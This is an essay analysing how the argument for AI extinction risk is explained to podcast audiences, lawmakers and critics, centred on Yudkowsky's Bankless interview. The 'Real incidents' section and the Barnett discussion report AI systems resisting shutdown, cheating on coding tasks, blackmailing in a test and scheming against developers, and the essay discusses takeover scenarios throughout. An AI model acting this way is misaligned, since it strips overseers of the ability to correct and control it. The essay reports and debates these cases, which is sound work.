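The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares replaced much of the talk about gradient descent with the slogan that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. When Greenberg asked for the basic argument, Soares began with that slogan. He said that developers get behavior nobody asked for, have very little ability to make an AI care about good things, and keep making these systems smarter. He argued that very smart systems with "weird alien drives" would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people would die as a side effect.

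That answer takes under a minute and includes most of MIRI's argument in some form. Soares says that developers can't choose an AI's goals and that people would lose. He leaves out the claim that developers get only one try, and he doesn't explain why an AI would have drives or why its purposes would leave no room for people. He explained later, on that last point, that an AI could probably get more of whatever it wanted by collecting more sunlight and running more computers.

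Soares called the answer "maybe too abstract" and listed questions Greenberg might want to ask next, including how AI could get smarter, why it would want strange things, and why and how it would kill people. Unlike Yudkowsky on EconTalk, Soares gave a rough outline first and then let his host choose which part to expand.

Soares also explained the slogan well. If an AI tries to escape from a lab, he said, nobody can search the code for a line that sets "escape lab" to true and change it to false. When ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop, which by his account largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", retraining led it to call itself MechaHitler. Soares somewhat overstated how helpless OpenAI was, since it also replaced the update that had caused the flattery with an earlier version, though that is different from repairing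 the new one.

Listeners may still draw the wrong lesson from the word "grown". Farmers grew reliable wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The slogan explains why nobody can read an AI's goals in its code. The claim that those goals will turn out badly needs separate support, for which Soares cites evolution and examples of misbehaving chatbots.

Soares deliberately left out one difficult idea, that an AI might improve itself over and over until it was far beyond human control. When Greenberg asked how central this idea was, Soares said it was "not central at all", though it was one reason why things might happen quickly. Leaving it out shortens the argument without weakening it, because MIRI's six steps don't depend on the idea either.

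### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried a plain version of the argument on people with little time and usually little background. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisors, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

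She quotes Yudkowsky's essay on inferential distance and follows its advice. She replaces "AGI", "machine learning" and "frontier systems" with plain explanations, and describes how developers make AI before she mentions that an AI might scheme against them. She wants lawmakers to be able to repeat the argument to colleagues and constituents, so she relies on a few memorable lines. One is "AI is grown, not built", from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others. Another is that companies are developing agents as well as tools.

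Before making the argument, she shows lawmakers the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies called for making the risk of extinction a global priority. Lawmakers read down the list of names, and she then explains what worries these people. If she opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. The journalist Gregory Warner, who hosts the podcast *The Last Invention*, became interested in a similar way. In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Gregory Warner Discusses*, he says he was hooked when he realized that people who make AI sensed it might kill everyone.

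The two memorable lines cover part of step 2 and the beginning of step 3, and the list of names takes the place of most of the rest. García Martínez covers part of step 4 when she corrects the idea that a scheming AI must be conscious or evil. She explains that it may simply have worked out that its developer's plan doesn't serve its long-term goals.

She leaves out step 6, and one of her comparisons could work against it. She argues that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe in advance, as the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft do. That is a clear case for regulation, but aircraft became safe partly because engineers studied crashes, and MIRI says nobody could do the same with a superintelligence.

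Plain wording also brought out beliefs that would otherwise have stayed hidden. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. When someone says vaguely "that won't happen", García Martínez recommends asking why, and then asking something like whether boards always prevent harm. A podcast guest could put such questions to the host but not to the audience.

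García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, although staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 she had held 140 first briefings and the campaign had over 100 supporters. She regards a public stance as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue. It is better evidence than polite applause, but the statement mainly reports what experts have said and asks for binding regulation, so a lawmaker could agree with all of it without knowing why an AI would harm anyone. She also says sign-ups became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part.

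Not every lawmaker will act on expert alarm alone. US congressman Ted Lieu had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports him saying that to write a law, he would need to know what threat or harm it was meant to stop. Explaining that to him would require some of the steps in the argument that the list of names replaces.

A commenter on the 2024 essay suggested avoiding the hard steps. People already understand that a dictator has to keep some subordinates happy, so advocates could warn that AI servants would remove this last restraint. The commenter believed the AI would depose the dictator too, but thought the simpler story might produce the same policies. The simpler story supports a different conclusion, and a listener who believed it might be satisfied with AI controlled only by democracies. García Martínez advises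 against changing the message to please an audience, because people will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker.

### Thirty-nine minutes for a general audience

Grace had long wanted more good short accounts of the danger, but kept putting off writing one. In 2026 the journalist Ben Bradford made a podcast version of her case. His weekly series, *Are We Doomed?*, began in April. Texas Public Radio's *A new NPR Network podcast asks the big question* (2026) describes the show's aim as helping listeners separate real dangers from overhyped fears. The series covers nuclear war, asteroids and the Yellowstone supervolcano as well as AI, so its audience includes people who came for the other topics and have never heard of LessWrong.

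In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), Grace says she is thrilled with how the episode turned out and recommends it to anyone who needs a quick explanation. It is about half as long as Yudkowsky's EconTalk interview. The explanation of the danger takes less than the full 39 minutes, because in part of the episode Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, discusses what to do about the problem.

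Her approval is useful evidence because she knows the argument's weak points. In 2023 she discussed her list of counterarguments to the basic case in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She would probably have noticed if Bradford had dropped a step she considered essential. But he was adapting her case, which may not include all of MIRI's steps or be stated with MIRI's confidence. An expert also can't easily judge whether a newcomer could follow the argument.

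### Real incidents

Communicators increasingly base their arguments on things AI systems have done, especially when they talk to politicians. García Martínez was already using a 2024 experiment in which leading models schemed against their developers' intentions, and she recommends concrete examples for people who have never seen AI do anything alarming. She found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. An incident and a sentence of explanation gave these listeners much of what the evolution comparison is meant to convey.

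By 2026 volunteers had plenty of such examples. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for meetings with US legislators, lists several:

- An AI controlling a robot changed its own code so that a person couldn't use the off button.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro altered a file's timestamp to protect another model's data from deletion, then refused a direct instruction to allow the shutdown.
- A model that trained on coding tasks learned to cheat by breaking out of its test setup.

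Incidents give listeners something to check and counter the objection that all this is science fiction. They support the claims that AI systems pursue results in ways nobody intended and that developers can't reliably prevent it. They provide much less evidence about whether a far more capable system would want resources that people need, or whether people could stop it. One-line summaries also leave out what the model had been told to do, which matters because Neel Nanda traced one apparent case of sabotaged shutdown to confused instructions.

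An incident can also revive the old misunderstanding that a machine needs an instinct to resist being switched off, which Omohundro spent years correcting. In April 2026 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeared on the podcast *Triggernometry* and, according to the notes in Singju Post (2026), discussed models that already show "self-preservation instincts".

People still use thought experiments. Soares mixed real chatbot failures with evolution and ants in one interview, and Wright and Shapira were still discussing the Darwinian case in March 2026. But politicians have begun to argue from real incidents. After an OpenAI test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless"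 and referred to other cases of "AI models going rogue".

Hawley's complaint is easy to understand without any of the steps in MIRI's argument. It also suggests that a more careful company could have avoided the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was reportedly preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, would need the stronger claim that even a careful company wouldn't know how to make it safe.

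## The view that plain words expose gaps in the argument itself

Some of the people Yudkowsky failed to persuade knew his argument well. They think the problem was the argument itself, and that clearer wording would only have made it easier to see. Most of their objections concern step 3 of MIRI's version, that developers can't give an AI the goals they want, and step 6, that developers can't learn by trial and error.

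Quintin Pope published a reply to the Bankless interview in March 2023. He goes through the conversation in order, quoting Yudkowsky and explaining where he disagrees. Two of Pope's objections drew especially useful replies.

### Is evolution a good guide to training?

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses a program that learns Pac-Man to illustrate the comparison with evolution. One procedure plays the game, and a second keeps editing the first so that it scores higher. In the human case, the brain is the player and natural selection does the editing.

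Pope objects that natural selection acted directly only on genes, not on anyone's habits or values. Genes build a brain that can learn, and the brain then picks up its habits and values within one lifetime. So a person who loves ice cream today developed that taste while growing up in a world with supermarkets, rather than carrying it over from the Stone Age.

Pope thinks the history of ice cream shows only that two learners who grow up in different settings turn out differently. That is much less surprising than what developers worry about, which is a single AI that learns in one setting and then misbehaves in another. People like ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. His lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often score an AI with another trained network whose exact preferences they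 don't know. A commenter added that this advice assumes developers want a well-behaved AI.

Pope also points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection had no way to favor people who cared about it. Human values appear throughout a language model's training data, so training could reinforce caring about them. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the usual answer, that knowing what your creator wants is different from wanting it. That is true, but it doesn't quite address Pope's point, because he claims only that this knowledge makes it possible for training to reinforce caring, not that the knowledge is enough.

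In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope applies the same reasoning to the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. He argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution, in which the animals in each generation go through billions of steps of learning and lose it all when they die.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ but doesn't think the differences affect his conclusions. That view needs a reason, and one LessWrong commenter offers a possible one. Perhaps evolution corresponds to all of an AI's training, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to what the AI learns while people use it. Contraception would then again be a case of a finished product behaving unexpectedly in a new setting. But this works only if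 an AI can learn enough during use to change what it pursues, and a chatbot may not be able to do that in a short conversation.

Ice cream was a bad example for the simpler reason that early humans had the ingredients for something richer in sugar and fat. Yudkowsky had said on Bankless that nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat, a claim plain enough for anyone to check against a table of nutritional values. A commenter under Pope's post worked out that equal parts of honey and animal fat, both available to early humans, are about 41% sugar and 50% fat, against roughly 20% and 10% for ice cream. A defender of the comparison conceded this but argued that the comparison still holds, because nobody could have guessed that people would prefer something cold with less sugar and fat. The defender admitted that this version is harder to explain to a general audience.

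### "Gets smarter as you run it"

Pope's other objection began with a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had used the game of Go to show how quickly AI can overtake people, and added that this happened without a system that "gets smarter as you run it". Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't get better at learning during training, and replied that they do.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, Yudkowsky called it "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope named this one, though he said he most wanted a response about evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that a person keeps learning from each day's experience, whereas GPT-4 is no smarter after answering a question. Yudkowsky's sentence contains no difficult words, but this reading had not occurred to Pope, who had read *AGI Ruin* and all of the Sequences.

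He added the correction to his post and argued that Yudkowsky was still wrong. OpenAI could let GPT-4 keep learning from its users, he wrote, but that would be expensive and would let people corrupt it with bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these didn't learn massively faster. He therefore didn't think one improvement would release a large amount of untapped ability. Yudkowsky's short reply had addressed only the misunderstanding, not evolution.

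Some LessWrong users were angry that he had dismissed a careful critic. Others pointed out that he had already debated well-informed critics at length, and that asking someone for their best point is different from refusing to engage.

### Critics write for insiders too

Pope's reply was no easier for newcomers to follow than the interview. He disputed Yudkowsky's claim that humans occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds by writing about "high dimensional data manifolds" with a small "intrinsic dimension". He meant that the AI systems people build resemble each other, and us, far more than the range of imaginable systems would suggest.

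One reader with no background in machine learning found the post dense and had to summarize it for herself, sometimes going back to the interview to work out what Pope was answering. She posted the summary in case it helped others, but she was still confused about why Yudkowsky treats today's progress as a sign that the AI he fears is coming, if that AI is very unlike today's. Another newcomer said that Yudkowsky made sense in the abstract but that they didn't understand enough to tell whether the rebuttals did. A third, who works in global health, found the post unusually clear.

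So a listener who can't follow the argument often can't follow the objections either, and may end up siding with whoever sounds more confident.

### Klein's objection

Ezra Klein made his objection in 2025 without technical terms. He suggested that current AI systems already do roughly what people want most of the time, and that developers could make a lot of progress by watching how each system behaves and improving the next one.

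According to one LessWrong listener, Yudkowsky answered that if today's chatbots had a lot of power, they would aim for something considerably different from what is truly good. The listener, a fan of his, found this poorly supported and didn't see why anyone should trust him to know "the personality of GPT 9". The listener thought there were better answers, such as that people might be unable to retrain or switch off a powerful superintelligence and so could no longer improve it step by step, but the conversation hardly touched on this.

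The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book contain a fuller answer, much like the one Soares gave Greenberg. Developers train chatbots to be friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, and most goals that could produce friendliness would turn out badly if a much more capable AI pursued them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that anyone could dismiss any good behavior this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of a plot, it makes sense to assume generosity. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their point is fair.

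The cookie example works partly because we already know a lot about coworkers. They are human, and few humans poison their colleagues. Also, nobody adjusted the coworker's brain to make them bring cookies. An AI's friendliness is weaker evidence of good intentions if developers trained it to be friendly, though it is still some evidence.

The book's online resources list several scandals as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all these things, so the cases fit a theory of human-like drives better. A commenter replied that this offers little comfort, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. If that is right, MIRI can drop the word "alien" without weakening its argument much.

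Barnett and colleagues also compare AI training to upbringing. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong will probably think so too. A MIRI staff member has used upbringing to argue the reverse, noting that many children learn to look obedient and then behave quite differently once they leave home. Both things happen, and neither example shows which one AI training resembles.

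Someone can accept what Klein said about current systems and still fear future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. The interview was therefore missing a reason why success with weaker systems wouldn't carry over to stronger ones.

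Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any fix has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees, and that Microsoft, for example, can resist a good deal of outside control but can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in a similar position, while people find problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about captive dragons that roast their owners once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. The story depends on the assumption that nobody can learn from young dragons how adult ones will behave, which is what the critics dispute.

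### Something to attack

The LessWrong reader who would have preferred a complete paper to the Patel interview wanted one that people could cite and attack. Someone suggested offering a writer money or co-authorship to produce it. A critic needs to know which claims an argument depends on, and an interview rarely makes that clear. When Pope criticized the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky told him to pick an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope had done so in a post seven months earlier, which by his account had drawn less than 5% as many comments as his reply to the podcast drew in a day.

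Barnett and colleagues complained in November 2025 that there was still no standard argument to answer. They treated the book as the closest thing to one and found that its main chapter on alignment contained an 800-word dialogue between aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no experiments.

This overlooks *The problem*, the written version MIRI published earlier that year. It is free, takes about half an hour to read, and lists its main claims, so a critic can say which one they reject. It doesn't fully satisfy the LessWrong reader, who also wanted open peer review. No experiment today could refute claims such as "ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals" outright, because they are about machines that don't exist yet.

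A commenter defended this kind of reasoning on the grounds that some dangers might not appear until systems are very capable. It would be unreasonable to demand data on a superintelligence before worrying about one. But readers who can't check an argument by experiment have to check it line by line, so writers have more reason than usual to write down every step.

### Inferential distance as a defense

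Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* gave speakers a reason to explain more. A LessWrong commenter who reread the essay saw that it could also apply to listeners. The commenter concluded that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even sounds ridiculous, inferential distance is a likelier explanation than a flaw in the argument.

This is often right. Short versions of sound arguments have many apparent gaps. But how far a listener should trust the rule depends on how likely the argument was to be sound before they noticed a gap. Suppose 80% of sound arguments and 95% of flawed ones seem to have a gap when a newcomer hears them in an hour.

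| Chance that the argument is sound | Before hearing it | After noticing a gap | If the gap remains after a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-established science | 99% | 98.8% | 91% |
| Disputed claim | 50% | 46% | 10% |

The last column assumes that a full explanation leaves a gap in 10% of sound arguments and 80% of flawed ones. All these figures are made up, but they show that noticing a gap in a short talk should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. The commenter's rule works for evolutionary biology because biologists have already earned a lot of trust, but it gives a newcomer no reason to trust a disputed claim. The listener learns much more by asking for the missing step and hearing the reply.

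People can use the rule to avoid answering criticism. An astrologer could tell every skeptic that they haven't studied enough charts. The more background an argument needs, the longer its defenders can put off criticism this way. Most people who finish hundreds of essays probably found the early ones convincing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is good.

LessWrong has its own version of this problem. In the comments on *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, one user regretted that "doomerism" had gained so much ground there. Another answered that Yudkowsky had started the site to produce people who could recognize the danger from AI. If so, we should expect many of its members to recognize it. A third user objected to treating honest doubters as outsiders, and wrote that Yudkowsky is the founder, "not a divinely inspired prophet".

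Blaming inferential distance is still reasonable when the listener has heard only a summary and the full argument addresses their objection. The Bankless listener who thought an AI without a body would be harmless was in that position, since Yudkowsky had a reply, though not everyone will find it convincing. Blaming distance is less reasonable once a critic has read the full argument and can say which step fails.

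### Testing where the gap is

Critics can show they understand an argument by restating it in a way its author accepts. Pope failed to do this with "gets smarter as you run it". He accepted the correction but still disagreed, so the misunderstanding wasn't the only reason for his doubt. Barnett and colleagues correctly report the book's prediction that AI will kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. But they later write that the theory would most naturally predict today's chatbots plotting to kill everyone, and they imagine friendly chatbots hiding "malicious motives". MIRI's argument doesn't involve malice, and MIRI gives little weight to good behavior by a system too weak to take over. An author could reject every restatement that makes the argument look weak, so a better judge might be someone who accepts the argument but didn't write it.

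People who know the argument well can still reject parts of it. Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at several AI labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute, debated at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records how they began. Each stated beliefs he thought the other might reject, and the other showed how strongly he disagreed by how high he held his hand. When Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, Irving signaled strong disagreement, which missing background does not explain well.

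Informed critics often reject the near-certainty of extinction while accepting that the danger is serious. One example is Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky singled out on Bankless as a critic with a coherent view. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk that AI kills everyone or takes the future out of human hands at about one in fifty, and complains that the book offers parables where it needs arguments. Max Harms of MIRI disagreed with his review but called him substantive and said he got the most important part right.

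Such disagreement shows that an argument doesn't convince everyone who understands it, but it doesn't show who is mistaken. *The title is reasonable*, a defense of the book, denies that its authors made obvious errors of reasoning. People who know the subject also still disagree about Klein's objection. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the cookie example, discussed AI with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. They agreed on more than their host expected, but Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they still differed over how much it matters that current AIs seem nice.

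The most direct test is to ask the speaker for the missing step. When Patel asked why an AI would seek power, Yudkowsky supplied it. A harder case is Christiano's argument that AI training is more like animal breeding than like natural selection, because developers choose what to encourage. He expected humans bred for friendliness to be friendly, at least within the range of human behavior we know. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops a similar comparison. In a LessWrong discussion of the book, a commenter asked for MIRI's answer because they had found none in the online resources for the relevant chapter.

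A MIRI staff member, speaking only for himself, replied with an analogy to tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green, so hunting didn't select against a color that humans find glaring. He argued that developers will similarly shape only the traits they know how to test. Many different AIs could pass the same tests, and most of them wouldn't be what the developers had in mind.

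The commenter found a gap in this too, because training favors simple systems over others that would also pass. MIRI therefore has to explain why a simple system that fits the training data would have the wrong goals. Another MIRI employee suggested that the data contains patterns developers don't notice, and that an AI may learn those along with the intended ones. This is a better argument than the one about tigers, and it can be put just as plainly by saying that developers don't know everything an AI learns from their data. The commenter replied that it differed from the argument in the original explanation. The commenter had already given MIRI $1,000 and handed copies of the book to two mathematics professors, so the complaint is unlikely to come from hostility or missing background.

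## Can a host translate during the interview? The Bankless conversation

A critic who knows the extinction argument can ask about a step that seems to be missing, while a host who is new to it can repeat the guest's point in his own words and see whether the guest accepts it. Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman did this often in the *Bankless* interview. They make a good test because, unlike Patel, they had prepared for an ordinary episode. They had planned to finish with cryptocurrency and ask whether AIs might one day use programmable money against people, but Adams said it all felt pointless by the time they got that far.

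### Twenty restatements

The table lists 20 of the hosts' restatements from the *Full Transcript*, in order. The last four come from the follow-up session.

| Host | Restatement | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | General intelligence is the range of things a system can do | Accepted, adding that it matters how much retraining each new thing takes |
| Adams | A superintelligence knows all the moves in advance | Corrected: it has good estimates |
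| Hoffman | Superintelligent AIs might enslave us | Corrected: they don't enslave anyone |
| Adams | The AI automatically hates us | Corrected: it neither hates nor loves people |
| Hoffman | It is indifferent to us | Accepted: what it cares about doesn't include people |
| Hoffman | We don't know what happens after superintelligence | Corrected: we can't predict its moves, but we can predict that it wins |
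| Adams | It is difficult to align an AI with even basic morality | Corrected: it is difficult to get one to copy a strawberry without destroying the world |
| Adams | Our tools are too blunt to program in morality | Accepted, with the strawberry again |
| Hoffman | The brain is an accidental by-product of a desire to reproduce | Passed over the word "desire" |
| Adams | The AI may just have the goals people programmed in | Corrected: nobody knows how to put goals in |
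| Hoffman | This is like *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people ignore an approaching asteroid | Passed over |
| Hoffman | If you're wrong about something, the rocket blows up | Accepted, adding that this rocket ignites the atmosphere |
| Hoffman | Using ChatGPT too much will ignite the sky | Corrected: the danger is in building more powerful systems |
| Adams | Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else knows a good way to go about designing a friendly AI | Corrected in part: he has some idea, but there may not be enough time |
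| Adams | It will happen too fast for people to see it coming | Accepted and made more precise |
| Adams | This is all a giant "Moloch trap" | Passed over |
| Hoffman | The AI would need advances in robotics to act in the physical world | Corrected: it only has to be smart enough to invent the technology |
| Hoffman | Much of the argument depends on an explosion of intelligence | Passed over |
| Hoffman | Companies do less than 1% of what they need to do on alignment | Accepted: ten times the money wouldn't get them to 10% |
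| Hoffman | Open sharing is the real danger, so this knowledge should stay private | Corrected: keeping it private will also kill you |

Yudkowsky corrected ten of these restatements, accepted six and passed over four. Some were half question, so another reader might count them slightly differently. Still, about half of what two attentive hosts thought they had heard was wrong, and this came out only because they said it back to him. Many listeners had probably misunderstood him in the same way.

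In all four cases that Yudkowsky passed over, the host had gone straight on to a question about something else. Adams, for example, called the AI race a "Moloch" trap, using the hosts' name for a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person has a reason to cheat. He then asked how many years were left, so Yudkowsky talked about years. But when Hoffman said that we don't know what happens after superintelligence, he stopped and asked, "Would you agree with that?"

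Yudkowsky said no, and gave one of his clearest explanations. Predicting the exact moves of the chess program Stockfish requires being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win, because they know it is trying to win. He predicted human extinction in the same way. He argued that the superintelligence would prefer some other arrangement of people's atoms to one that left them alive, and would be able to bring it about.

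He passed over one restatement that mattered a good deal. Hoffman said that much of the argument depended on intelligence growing exponentially, then asked what AI companies were doing about alignment. MIRI's six steps don't depend on exponential growth, but Hoffman had good reason to think the argument did. In the first interview, Yudkowsky had described a disaster that began with an AI that could write the next AI, a process that "snowballs". Since the restatement went uncorrected, a listener who doubted exponential growth could reasonably dismiss the rest of the argument.

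Yudkowsky sometimes agreed with a host who had misunderstood him. He agreed with Adams that the tools were too blunt to program in morality. Soon afterwards, Adams asked what "utility functions" an AI would pursue, and whether these were just the ones people had programmed in, "like make an identical strawberry". Adams was using Yudkowsky's term and example to say the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky replied that his whole point was that nobody knows how to get goals into a system.

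The corrections didn't always last, either. At the start, Adams asked whether ChatGPT would "turn evil and enslave the human race". Yudkowsky answered only that ChatGPT wasn't smart enough, and Hoffman was still talking about enslavement about twenty minutes later. Yudkowsky then explained that an AI wouldn't hate people. But when Adams asked why good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones, Yudkowsky replied that the first very powerful AI would be "evil". He was probably borrowing Adams's wording, but the word implies the malice he had ruled out.

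The first version of the transcript obscured some of Yudkowsky's corrections. Rob Bensinger, who produced a corrected version, listed errors in the first one under the *Full Transcript*. The first version ran Yudkowsky's "It doesn't hate you" into Adams's question, so Adams seemed to contradict himself. It also changed the "no" in Yudkowsky's reply about ChatGPT to "know" and attributed it to Hoffman.

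### The efficient market comparison

Yudkowsky's best explanation used something the audience already understood. Adams had asked how superintelligence differs from general intelligence. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could rely on everyone knowing the efficient market hypothesis, and Adams told him, "We're all crypto investors here." The comparison then went as follows:

1. If you pick a stock at random, such as Microsoft, you can't predict next week's price better than the market does, because the price already reflects everything you know.
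2. Actions can be efficient in the same sense. Stockfish's move may not be the best possible one, but if you replace it with your own choice, you will do worse.
3. A superintelligence would be like this about everything, compared with all of humanity. If you think you see a better way for it to reach its goals, you are mistaken.

He backed up the first step with arithmetic. If you could beat the market on even 10% of prices, you could trade only those and double your money every day, which nobody can do. He later gave the example of an uncle with an elaborate story about Microsoft stock. You know the uncle is wrong without checking the story, because if he were right, the price would already have moved. Investors have learned to defer to prices, and Yudkowsky was asking them to imagine deferring to a machine about everything else.

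But as soon as Yudkowsky finished the third step, Adams said that a superintelligence would know all the chess moves in advance. He probably got this from the chess half of the comparison, since no investor thinks prices predict the future perfectly. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying it would have "a good probability distribution" over people's moves and would have worked out replies to the good ones. He could have made the same point with prices. An efficient price often turns out to be wrong, but you can't tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

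The comparison explains how capable a superintelligence would be, but not why it would hurt anyone, because a market price has no goals. It also doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Investors know that prices are hard to beat because many people with money at stake compete to correct them. Yudkowsky gave no similar reason why a machine's judgment would be hard to beat on every subject. He admitted that markets sometimes fail, as they did early in the COVID pandemic, and said that a superintelligence wouldn't be perfect either but would have a massive advantage.

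Familiar words could also mislead this audience. Yudkowsky said that "people in crypto" were good at breaking things and that some of them might try breaking AI systems instead. He meant cryptography, the science of codes, but the hosts and their listeners usually take "crypto" to mean cryptocurrency. The corrected transcript adds the missing letters in brackets.

### Slowing down and asking simple questions

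After Yudkowsky described how an AI might kill everyone, Hoffman said they had "sped run" several concepts, as a gamer races through a game. He said he wanted to go back through them one at a time: alignment, the point at which AI starts improving itself, and what happens when people are to AIs as ants are to people.

He did not follow his own advice at first. He asked how close the world was to that point, and Yudkowsky answered, "How the heck would I know?" Hoffman then asked Yudkowsky to explain the alignment problem. Without that explanation, the listeners would have heard how everyone might die but little about why an AI would kill them.

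Adams helped by being willing to sound naive. Hoffman had asked about alignment in terms of morality and ethics, and Adams added "the dumb way to ask that question", which was why the AI would hate us and want to kill us all. His question got a short answer that most people could follow, which was that the AI has no feelings toward people and can use their atoms.

Later Adams said he had some questions that "the 10-year-old in me" wanted to ask, because many listeners were probably wondering about them too. The first was why good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to make a good one, and that the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody learned how. This is a good answer because it shows the listener the mistaken assumption in Adams's question, which is that both kinds of AI would exist.

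The second question was why everyone building AI couldn't agree to be very careful, the way countries had so far avoided destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that the heads of the major labs seemed openly contemptuous of the danger and that politicians didn't understand it. He added that nobody can calculate how powerful an AI has to be before it is deadly, so scientists can't give politicians a limit to enforce.

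Adams's best restatement came soon after, when he said that, unlike global warming, the disaster would arrive too suddenly for people to see it coming. Yudkowsky put this more formally, predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed one million people. Adams's version could mean almost anything from a day to a decade. Yudkowsky's prediction would be proved wrong if weaker AIs killed a million people first, and it implies that listeners can't count on a smaller disaster as a warning.

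### Several questions at once

In the introduction, Adams said that they could have done a better job, and that he had sometimes peppered Yudkowsky with questions when his guest was probably ready for only one. At one point in the transcript, for example, Adams asked why an AI couldn't be nice like a gentle parent, what its goals were, why they couldn't match at least some of ours, and why it couldn't mostly ignore us, as we do ants unless they get into the house.

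Yudkowsky said there were "a bunch of different questions there". He answered the one about niceness first, saying that possible minds vary enormously and some are nice, but that nobody knows how to pick out a nice one. When he asked which question Adams wanted next, Adams moved on to morality, and nobody returned to the ants.

The ants were the most important part, because a listener who pictures an AI ignoring people has no reason to expect extinction. In the follow-up session, Adams relayed a listener's question about why an AI couldn't just leave Earth, and said he and Hoffman had wondered about this when they talked after the interview. He then asked why an AI couldn't live alongside people, as people do with many other animals. He had asked essentially the same thing three times, and the step he was missing was instrumental convergence.

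Adams also asked, all at once, whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus, why other smart people in the field weren't as alarmed, and whether he could give the strongest version of their arguments. Yudkowsky said it wasn't the consensus, and that the critics who knew the arguments were blindly optimistic, as scientists often are before a problem has defeated them a few times. He didn't give their strongest arguments, a request that would have been harder to skip if Adams had made it separately. Later he recommended Paul Christiano as the main technical opponent but didn't explain what Christiano thought.

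### New ideas in the answers

Yudkowsky made translating harder for the hosts too, by answering questions with ideas that themselves needed explaining. Adams asked what a superintelligence would do that people couldn't. Yudkowsky's answer soon turned into the scenario in which an AI kills everyone with diamond-like bacteria that copy themselves. Adams said he had "a million questions" and let Hoffman go first.

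According to the chapter list in Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the discussion of alignment starts at 32:50, after this scenario. Listeners therefore heard how an AI might kill them (step 5 of MIRI's six steps) before they heard why it would want to (steps 3 and 4).

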